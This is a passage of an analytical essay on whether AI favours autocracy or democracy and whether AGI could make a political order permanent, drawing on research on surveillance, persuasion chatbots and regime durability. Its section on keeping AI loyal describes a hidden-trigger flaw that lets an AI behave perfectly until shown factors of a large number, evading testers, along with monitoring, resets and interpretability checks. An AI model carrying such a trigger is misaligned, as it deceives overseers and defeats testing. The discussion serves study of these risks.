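Flattery from officials can be just as harmful. During China's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that villages could not spare, and tens of millions of people died. Milder exaggeration persists. In 2022, the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

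*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can leave autocrats worse informed. A model that learns from censored posts and false statistics will repeat their errors, and its answers may look more objective than an official's report. Democracies also use biased data, but people there can see the harm and object to it. If a hiring algorithm discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can protest or sue with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the rulers may never learn of the same bias. A ruler who trusts such a system could become more confident as his information gets worse, which would also make him more dangerous to other countries.

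The reply is that AI can give a ruler information that nobody has an incentive to falsify. People lie in surveys, but they find it harder to fake where they go, what they buy and whom they call. A government can measure a harvest from satellite images instead of relying on the local Party secretary's report. The Chinese state also tolerates some online complaints because Beijing learns about local problems from them. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* describes how the state uses the internet to monitor people while preventing them from using it to free themselves.

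Both sides are partly right, because a ruler needs more than one kind of information. AI is already good at identifying who attended a protest. It is probably much worse at detecting when a ruler's favourite policy is failing, because people who know they are being watched change what they write, and officials still decide what goes into many databases.

The November 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions fit this account. They spread to several large cities within days, despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. Police then used phone data and other surveillance to trace participants. But the government also dropped most of the restrictions in early December, so the protests seem to have given it information that its surveillance had not, or at least led it to act on information it already had.

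### Whether openness still pays

Even if AI helps autocrats control their people, autocracies could fall behind economically. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent over the following 25 years. One common explanation is that people invent less if a ruler can take what they build. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, dropped out of public view for months after angering the Chinese Communist Party.

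*AI-tocracy* complicates this by finding that spending on repression can also fund innovation. Facial-recognition companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of roughly 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The effect was smaller for companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. Access to data is a likely reason. One police contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

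These figures count registered products, few of which are breakthroughs. Beraja and colleagues also could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. The effect may be weaker for language models, which learn mostly from text that police do not own. Censorship also limits the data Chinese developers can use. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard that requires companies to exclude any source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal or undesirable information". Companies must also test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

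China's best models are still only about six to eight months behind America's, with far fewer chips, so these rules have not been crippling. *From the J Curve to the L Curve* (Bris, 2026) goes further, arguing that competitiveness and democracy are becoming less closely linked. It cites Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the top five economies in a 2026 competitiveness ranking. Both are small trading centres, so they are weak evidence on whether a large autocracy can lead the world in research. China is a much better test, and its record suggests that an autocracy can stay close to the frontier, though it is less clear whether one can lead.

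### Persuasion, trust and surveillance in democracies

Democracies are vulnerable too, because voters can be misled. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

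These effects are large for political messages, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters would not do for long. Competing parties can also use the same technology. The effects would matter more if one party or company controlled the assistant that most people used every day, which an autocratic government can more or less arrange.

AI can damage trust without persuading anyone, because once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician can dismiss a real one. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this "liar's dividend" in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true story misinformation won back some support when people read about the scandal, but not when they saw it on video. Video may offer less protection against such false denials as fakes improve.

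Democratic governments also watch their citizens, sometimes with similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites British documents on live facial recognition and reports on predictive policing in Xinjiang. The difference is mostly in what people can do about it. In 2020 a man in Cardiff won a Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. Massachusetts has restricted police use of the technology after public complaints about racial bias, which *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites as an example of politics preventing dangerous uses. But the same essay predicts that governments will adopt AI first where the public has least oversight, and British police resumed using facial recognition under new rules. So these checks can change how a government uses surveillance, but they often do not stop it from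 spreading.

### AI that helps citizens deliberate

The best-known evidence that AI can benefit democracies comes from a Google DeepMind study, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked small groups of British people to write their opinions on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would endorse. Participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it.

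More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to minority objections.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, but a model could mediate for thousands of groups at once, which no team of people could do. But the model did not check whether participants' claims were true, and the groups had no power to decide anything. An autocrat could use a similar system to learn what people would accept while denying them a vote. Whether AI mediation strengthens democracy therefore depends on whether governments have to act on the results.

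### What the democracy data show

V-Dem now counts slightly more autocracies than democracies. Its *Democracy Report 2025* found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. It estimated that about 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies. India accounts for about 18 percentage points of that, and its rating, which V-Dem changed to autocracy in its 2021 report, is disputed. The American organisation Freedom House, which uses different methods, recorded a decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024.

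The timing is a reason not to blame AI for most of this decline, which began years before police could buy good facial recognition and long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many of the governments that weakened democracy did so by taking over courts, broadcasters and election commissions, which requires no AI. The period also included a financial crisis, the spread of social media and a pandemic. As with surveillance exports, even a close correlation between AI purchases and democratic decline would not show which caused the other.

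The data also do not rule out an effect of AI. If AI helps autocrats survive, the evidence would be revolutions that fail or never start, and counting democracies is a poor way to detect those. A better test would compare how often autocracies fall before and after they adopt AI surveillance, but too few have fallen recently for a reliable comparison. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh is one that fell. It had extensive surveillance and shut down the internet during protests in 2024, but collapsed that August when the army would not keep shooting at the crowds.

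### Predictions about AGI

Claims that AI will make autocracy the more stable system are mostly forecasts about AI much better than today's. Ian Bremmer, the founder of Eurasia Group, argues in an essay in the Nepali Times that AI will have this effect. Two decades ago he used a J-shaped curve to relate a country's openness to its stability. Closed dictatorships were fairly stable, mature democracies were more so, and countries in between were the most likely to break down.

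Bremmer thinks technology changes the shape of this curve. The early internet spread information and helped citizens against their rulers, but large datasets and targeted algorithms have since concentrated power. He expects AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile at first. Later, as a few governments or companies gain control of the best models, the curve would reverse and closed systems would become the most stable. He expects the United States to become more centralised too, with a small group of technology owners in charge.

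He offers no data for this, and some of his examples fit poorly. He mentions Hungary and Turkey, where governments muzzled the press and politicised the courts, but neither needed AI for that. His forecast also depends on control of the best models becoming concentrated. He acknowledges that open models could prevent this, and so far they have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. His argument is stronger if an intelligence explosion leaves them further behind.

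Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could push free societies out of this corridor in either direction. If AGI mainly strengthens the state, it could produce a "despotic Leviathan" that monitors everyone and automates decisions that officials used to make with some discretion. If it mainly strengthens companies, criminals and other private groups, the result could be an "absent Leviathan", a government too weak to enforce its own laws.

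Each danger can make the other worse. A government that fears AI-equipped criminals or terrorists has a good excuse to demand more surveillance, while one that gives up surveillance altogether may be unable to protect people from them. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. The framework explains why simply limiting the state would be a poor defence of liberty, but it cannot show which danger is greater or whether democracies are more likely than autocracies to fail.

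An autocracy would not gain these powers just by buying AGI, either. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose model identified fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. AGI could remove this obstacle if it also replaced the officials, but current systems mostly depend on the institutions that use them.

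AGI might also change the dictator's dilemma. An AI adviser can't be imprisoned, so it could tell a ruler that his policy was failing when his ministers were too afraid to. China's rules for public chatbots would not prevent this, because the Party could keep an uncensored model for its own use. But this would help only a ruler who wanted the truth. A ruler who disliked the AI's advice could have it retrained until it agreed with him, whereas a minister who brings bad news can at least resign or find allies.

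## Whether AI could make a political order permanent

An autocracy that AI kept in power for another fifty years would still fall far short of step 5 of the lock-in argument. Step 5 requires the leader's order to survive every later rival, crisis and change of heart, and most political orders have lasted no longer than a human lifetime.

### How long political orders have lasted

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. Iran has never been a democracy, but by this definition it has had two regimes since 1925, because clerics replaced the shah and his circle in 1979. A regime can also outlive its leader. After extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took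 over from within the same inner circle and little changed.

The average dictator held power for about seven years before being ousted, and the average regime lasted about twice as long. A regime's yearly chance of collapse ranged from about 2 percent for monarchies to 13 percent for military regimes. Fewer than half of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy. Autocracy as a type of government has therefore been much more durable than any particular autocracy, so predicting that the world will stay largely authoritarian is a much weaker claim than predicting that the Chinese Communist Party will rule forever.

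How long a democracy lasts depends heavily on wealth. In the 1990s the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues estimated that a democracy could expect to last about eight years in the poorest countries and about a hundred in fairly prosperous ones. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 have lasted less than twenty years on average, which makes the American one an extreme exception. Some dynasties lasted longer. The Ottomans ruled for about six centuries and Korea's Joseon dynasty for five, but the Ottomans fell after losing the First World War and the Joseon when Japan annexed Korea.

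### The Soviet Union and Confucian government

Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, and no foreign army ended it. Three elderly Soviet leaders died within 28 months, and in 1985 the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Even Yuri Andropov, who had spent years detecting disloyalty as head of the KGB, had helped promote Gorbachev, under whom the system collapsed. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the Party much faster than he intended. In August 1991 hardliners detained him and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days.

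Confucian government lasted far longer, because it did not depend on any one dynasty. Han emperors gave Confucian teaching official support in the second century BC. From the early fourteenth century until 1905, candidates for office studied the Confucian classics with the commentaries of one twelfth-century scholar, Zhu Xi. China's Mongol rulers introduced that syllabus, and the next two dynasties kept it. Conquerors needed trained officials, and Confucian scholars taught those officials to be loyal.

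The tradition also changed a good deal. Zhu Xi's version responded to Buddhism, which Confucius had never encountered. Confucianism lost its official position after defeats by Japan and the European powers convinced many Chinese officials that the examinations could not produce a modern state. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the rise of Confucianism in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to show how a set of values can entrench itself, and its later history shows that foreign competition can end even a long period of dominance.

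Economists have looked for such persistence statistically. Melissa Dell found that Peruvian districts where Spain had forced people to work in mines until 1812 still had about 25 percent lower household consumption two centuries later. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that massacred Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

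Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, thinks many results of this kind may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, and two unrelated patterns that vary smoothly across a map will often seem to match. Ordinary tests exaggerate the match because they treat hundreds of neighbouring towns as independent evidence. In a 2019 paper, Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with smooth random patterns. For most of the studies, these patterns often explained the modern data better than the historical variable did.

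Kelly's criticism does not show that history leaves no traces, and some of the studies may hold up. But those studies concern traces such as poverty and prejudice, not the survival of a political order. Spain's empire in Peru, for example, fell two hundred years ago, even if its effects on the mining districts persist.

### The arithmetic of permanence

If a political order has the same chance h of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly small yearly risks compound.

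| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | About 1 in a million | Almost never | Almost never |
| 2% (monarchies) | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost never |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A 1 percent yearly risk of falling is already low for a regime by historical standards. A ruler who cut that risk to 0.01 percent would make his regime a hundred times safer, but it would still probably fall within 10,000 years. To have even a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need the yearly risk in the last row, 0.0001 percent.

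Every cause of collapse matters over such periods. Suppose a regime's 1 percent annual risk of collapse consists of 0.4 percent from succession and 0.2 percent each from foreign attack, social change and revolt. If AI removed every risk except revolt, the regime would have an 82 percent chance of surviving a century, but only about a one in 500 million chance of surviving 10,000 years.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk that an order will end, however, raises its estimated chance of lasting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI can bring that risk down to one in a million, and an 80 percent chance that it will stay at 1 percent. They should then give the order about a 20 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the first possibility. The fate of past regimes is therefore weaker evidence against permanence than it looks, because the estimate depends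 on whether AI can make an order almost perfectly stable, which no past government had the means to try.

### Succession and the outside world

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asks in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether totalitarian regimes fell because of an inherent weakness or because their leaders made avoidable mistakes. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake its people as well as rule them, as Stalin's and Mao's did.

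Poor performance did not bring these governments down. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Caplan attributes the change to succession. The next generation of leaders was no longer willing to make the sacrifices that totalitarian rule required, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves.

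A regime could protect its future leaders from such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it could not borrow foreign ideas, and its neighbours might eventually become strong enough to remove it at little risk. Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear. A few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would mostly escape it too.

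He also thinks better surveillance would matter less than people assume, because the main danger to such a regime comes from secret sceptics near the top. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify those sceptics, and about medicine that would keep a dictator alive.

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall. He admits that these are guesses, but they show how much weight he gives to the existence of other countries.

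Caplan relies on very few cases and probably gives too much credit to the choice of leader. A hardliner who took over the Soviet Union in 1985 would still have inherited a stagnating economy and restless republics. But North Korea fits his argument, since its regime has now lasted longer than Soviet communism did, though with Chinese help.

AGI could weaken Caplan's dilemma without a world government. A closed country whose AI did first-rate research would need foreign ideas less, so it might isolate its elite and still keep up. Caplan did not expect one country to take over the world through AI. Bostrom had suggested this, and Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would make it very hard for the first country to keep a monopoly for long enough. He thought a world government would begin democratically and might then decay.

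### How AGI might remove the old causes of collapse

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, discusses four things that have brought down or changed governments and explains how AGI could help remove each.

Foreigners have destroyed states by conquest, as the Spanish and their local allies did to the Aztec empire. Their arrival alone has also led states to change. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper assumes a government that dominates the whole world, so there would be no outsiders to conquer it or prompt it to change.

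Leaders also grow old and die, and their successors may want something else. Francisco Franco named Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969 and assured Spaniards that everything was securely settled. Franco died in 1975, and Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years later. Curing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and his co-authors cite. AI would address the problem better, because a system that doesn't age and exists in many copies could enforce a founder's wishes long after his death.

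Founders can leave written instructions, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, a founder could leave an AI that had spent years learning what he meant and could judge cases he never imagined. The AI would also need the power to enforce its judgments. Lenin dictated a note urging the Party to remove Stalin as general secretary, but Party leaders kept Stalin after hearing it in 1924, after Lenin's death. They could have ignored an AI that had learned Lenin's views just as easily, unless the army and police took orders from it.

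New technologies and ways of living can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. Printing helped Protestantism spread. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that such changes will stop once people have made every important invention. They could stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

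Revolts succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Loyal AI in the army and police would neither join a revolt nor stand aside, and overwhelming force would defeat the rebels. The government could also assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock for a year would have cost about $700 trillion, more than six times the world's annual output.

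But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten more years, the bill would fall to roughly one year's world output at the slower rate, or about 2 percent of that at the faster rate. The government could probably also use much less surveillance, since it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

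### Keeping the AI loyal

A government that depended on AI in this way would last only as long as the AI kept the values it started with.

Random errors are the easiest threat to deal with. Engineers can store the same data in many places and correct any copy that differs from the rest. They can also have several copies of an AI decide by majority vote. If each copy of an AI judge has an independent 1 percent chance of getting a case wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

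Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy had the same flaw, with a 0.01 percent chance each year of causing the order to collapse, the order would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, however many copies there were.

Learning is a likely source of shared mistakes. AI that runs a country has to learn about new events, and what it learns might change its goals, as happens with people. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests some defences. The government could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different account of the situation and have them debate. Systems that had learned much less, and so had less opportunity to change, could supervise those that needed long experience.

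The paper acknowledges that testing could miss some disloyal AIs. Nobody can factor certain very large numbers, but anyone who sees the factors can easily check them. An AI could therefore behave perfectly until someone showed it those factors, and testers could not trigger the disloyal behavior because they could not produce the factors. The government could respond by supervising the AI closely whenever it met something its testers could not have created. If researchers learned to interpret the AI's internal workings well enough, the government could also examine them for signs of disloyalty.

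If all this failed, a government that was frightened enough could forbid the AI, and perhaps everyone else, to study ideas that might change its values. It could even halt technological progress. That would be fatal if a rival kept advancing, but a government with no rivals could survive it.

### What the argument assumes

This shows at most that lasting stability is feasible, and only if people have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it.

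Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant government would need only a fairly easy version of this achievement. Its AI could be slow and expensive, because the government could ban faster rivals. Small differences between the AI's values and the founders' might not matter either, since the alternative is to trust a long series of human successors. This is reasonable for a government that is already dominant, but a state still racing for dominance could not rely on slow, expensive AI, so it might become dominant using systems it did not fully trust.

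*AGI and Lock-in* expresses the most confidence that values could be stored and a dominant government defended, though it notes uncertainty about whether hackers could cause worldwide damage. It expresses less confidence that AI could be made loyal and kept that way, because nobody can list every way values might drift. Natural disasters seem a minor problem. Toby Ord put the risk that one will destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and AI with its own energy supply could survive many disasters that would kill people.

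According to the paper, it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it never meets aliens. The paper also gives a more cautious minimum probability of 20 percent. Both estimates are judgements about technology that does not exist, and the gap between them shows how imprecise such judgements are.

### Permanence by stages

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) goes further and argues that events this century are fairly likely to shape the future permanently. He expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

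Rulers could make their power permanent in stages, without a perfect system from the start. If a government could make itself safe for ten years, it could use that time to make itself safe for another twenty, then forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

But longer periods alone are not enough. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. It needs 17 periods to pass a million years, and its chance of surviving them all is 17 percent. If its risk of falling also halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81 percent. So the government must keep learning to protect itself faster than new dangers appear.

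MacAskill also describes ways a political order could last without a single world power. Two countries could build AI that enforces a treaty between them, provided each could verify the AI's goals. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several states could keep theirs forever, including any star systems they had settled.

People could also fix their own values, for example by making themselves unable to doubt a religion. A government could go further and design the next generation to support it, and a dictatorship that did this would need very few police.

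Forethought lists centuries of religious and political purges to show that rulers will want this kind of control. The purges are good evidence of that motive, but they did not always succeed. The campaign against the Cathars of southern France eliminated their religion. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and required people to attend Catholic Mass, but her sister Elizabeth banned the Mass soon after succeeding her. AI could make an ambition like Mary's more achievable, but it would also do so for a rival like Elizabeth if she got control of it first.

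80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more sceptical, at least about whether a totalitarian regime could become permanent. Such a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. Each of these is difficult by itself. MacAskill's best reply is that AGI could help with all of them at once.

### Changing minds, factions and bad rules

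*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build a political order they could not later change. A ruler who can still give the AI new instructions may change policy in surprising ways. Mao denounced American imperialism for decades and then welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing in 1972. An immortal Mao might have stayed in power while changing most of his policies, which would lock in the ruler but not his doctrine.

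Fear could keep a dictator in office even after he stopped believing in his cause. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of leaders who ruled largely without constraint from a party or army ended up in exile, in prison or dead soon after losing power. Leaders of all kinds were more than twice as likely to avoid these outcomes if democracy followed. AI might make it easier to step down, because a system reliable enough to protect a regime forever could also protect a former dictator from his successors.

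Disagreement among the founders could be a bigger obstacle. People can accept an ordinary constitution they dislike because they hope to amend it, or because it leaves the hardest questions vague. If the text will bind everyone forever, each faction has much more to lose, and one may prefer to fight before the AI takes over. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that factions could build AI to enforce a compromise between their values. The factions would then not have to trust each other to keep the bargain, but they would still have to agree on its terms.

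Even rules that everyone accepts can turn out badly. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single member of parliament could end a session and block all its decisions. Nobles valued this veto as protection against tyranny. By the eighteenth century, Russia and other powers were paying members to use it, so the state could not raise a proper army. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but within four years neighbouring powers had divided up the rest of the country.

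An AI loyal to the nobles' words would have kept the veto, while one loyal to their purpose might have abolished it but would have needed to decide what that purpose was. Storing a founder's mind helps only if the founder would have known what to do, and an order written during an intelligence explosion might be especially poor because its founders would have so little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical twentieth century in which events happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

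However, a political order with bad rules can still last. The Polish veto helped destroy the state because Poland had powerful neighbours. A world government would have none, so with the same flaw it could remain incompetent for a very long time.

### Whether a liberal order could be permanent

Robin Hanson, an economist, describes lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* as the point when the values that control people's actions stop changing. That makes a liberal lock-in nearly a contradiction, because people in a liberal society are supposed to be free to change their values. The definition based on prediction allows a liberal lock-in more easily, since an order can be nearly certain to keep holding elections even if nobody knows who will win them.

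Fixing political outcomes is different from protecting people's ability to change them. A permanent law on taxes, religion or the family would fix an outcome, even if liberals wrote it. Guaranteeing free elections, free speech, independent courts and the right to organise against the government would protect later generations' ability to change almost everything else.

MacAskill suggests that the American founders' liberal values could last for an extremely long time if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI to enforce them. But the founders' Constitution protected slavery as well as those values. Until 1808, no amendment could let Congress ban the import of slaves. An amendment abolishing slavery needed the support of three quarters of the states, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33, more than enough to block it. The amendment that abolished slavery was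 ratified only after a civil war.

An AI that had faithfully enforced the US Constitution's original amendment rules and prevented rebellion might have preserved slavery for as long as the slave states wanted it. Enslaved people, who were most affected, had no vote. A guarantee of elections is therefore worth little unless it also settles who may take part, and AI could make that question harder if people come to think that some digital minds deserve votes too.

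Modern Germany has tried more carefully to protect people's ability to change their political order. Its 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. It also says that the German people may freely adopt a different constitution. Lawyers disagree about how the two provisions fit together, but the tension is hard to avoid. If a majority can vote to end elections, one bad decade could take the choice away from everyone born later. Preventing that requires denying voters the power to change at least one thing.

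Most liberals could probably accept the second limit, since an election that abolishes elections takes power from future voters. Enforcing it is harder, because AI that protected elections would have to disobey an elected president who tried to cancel them, and so would need to be stronger than the government. Voters would then depend on an AI they could not remove. If they could remove it, perhaps through large majorities in several votes over many years, the order would be safer from sudden mistakes but no longer permanent. With even a 0.1 percent chance each year that voters would use this power to end democracy, the order would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

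This gives an autocrat who wants permanence an advantage. He can try to close every route to change, whereas liberals have to keep some open, and their opponents can use them. *AGI and Lock-in* nevertheless argues that an order people could change only by voting might be good, and that some stability may be necessary to keep a worse order from becoming permanent.

Even without government coercion, a free society could also lose the ability to revise its values. MacAskill worries that if people could choose the beliefs of their children, or of AI systems that might one day outnumber humans, they would pass on the moral opinions of their own time. Social pressure might lead most people to choose the same opinions. Caplan is less worried about parents using genetic engineering, because he expects different parents to want different things. His optimism seems less justified for AI, since a few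 companies might design most of the AI systems people use.

Emigration, like elections and free speech, can help correct a government's mistakes. An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues against world government partly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet", a corrective that Bostrom's bad singleton also lacks. A coalition of democracies that dominated the world could allow free movement and still leave people with nowhere different to go, if every country followed the same rules. To properly protect people's ability to correct mistakes, the coalition would probably have to let some countries govern themselves in ways it disliked, and one of them might eventually become strong enough to challenge it.
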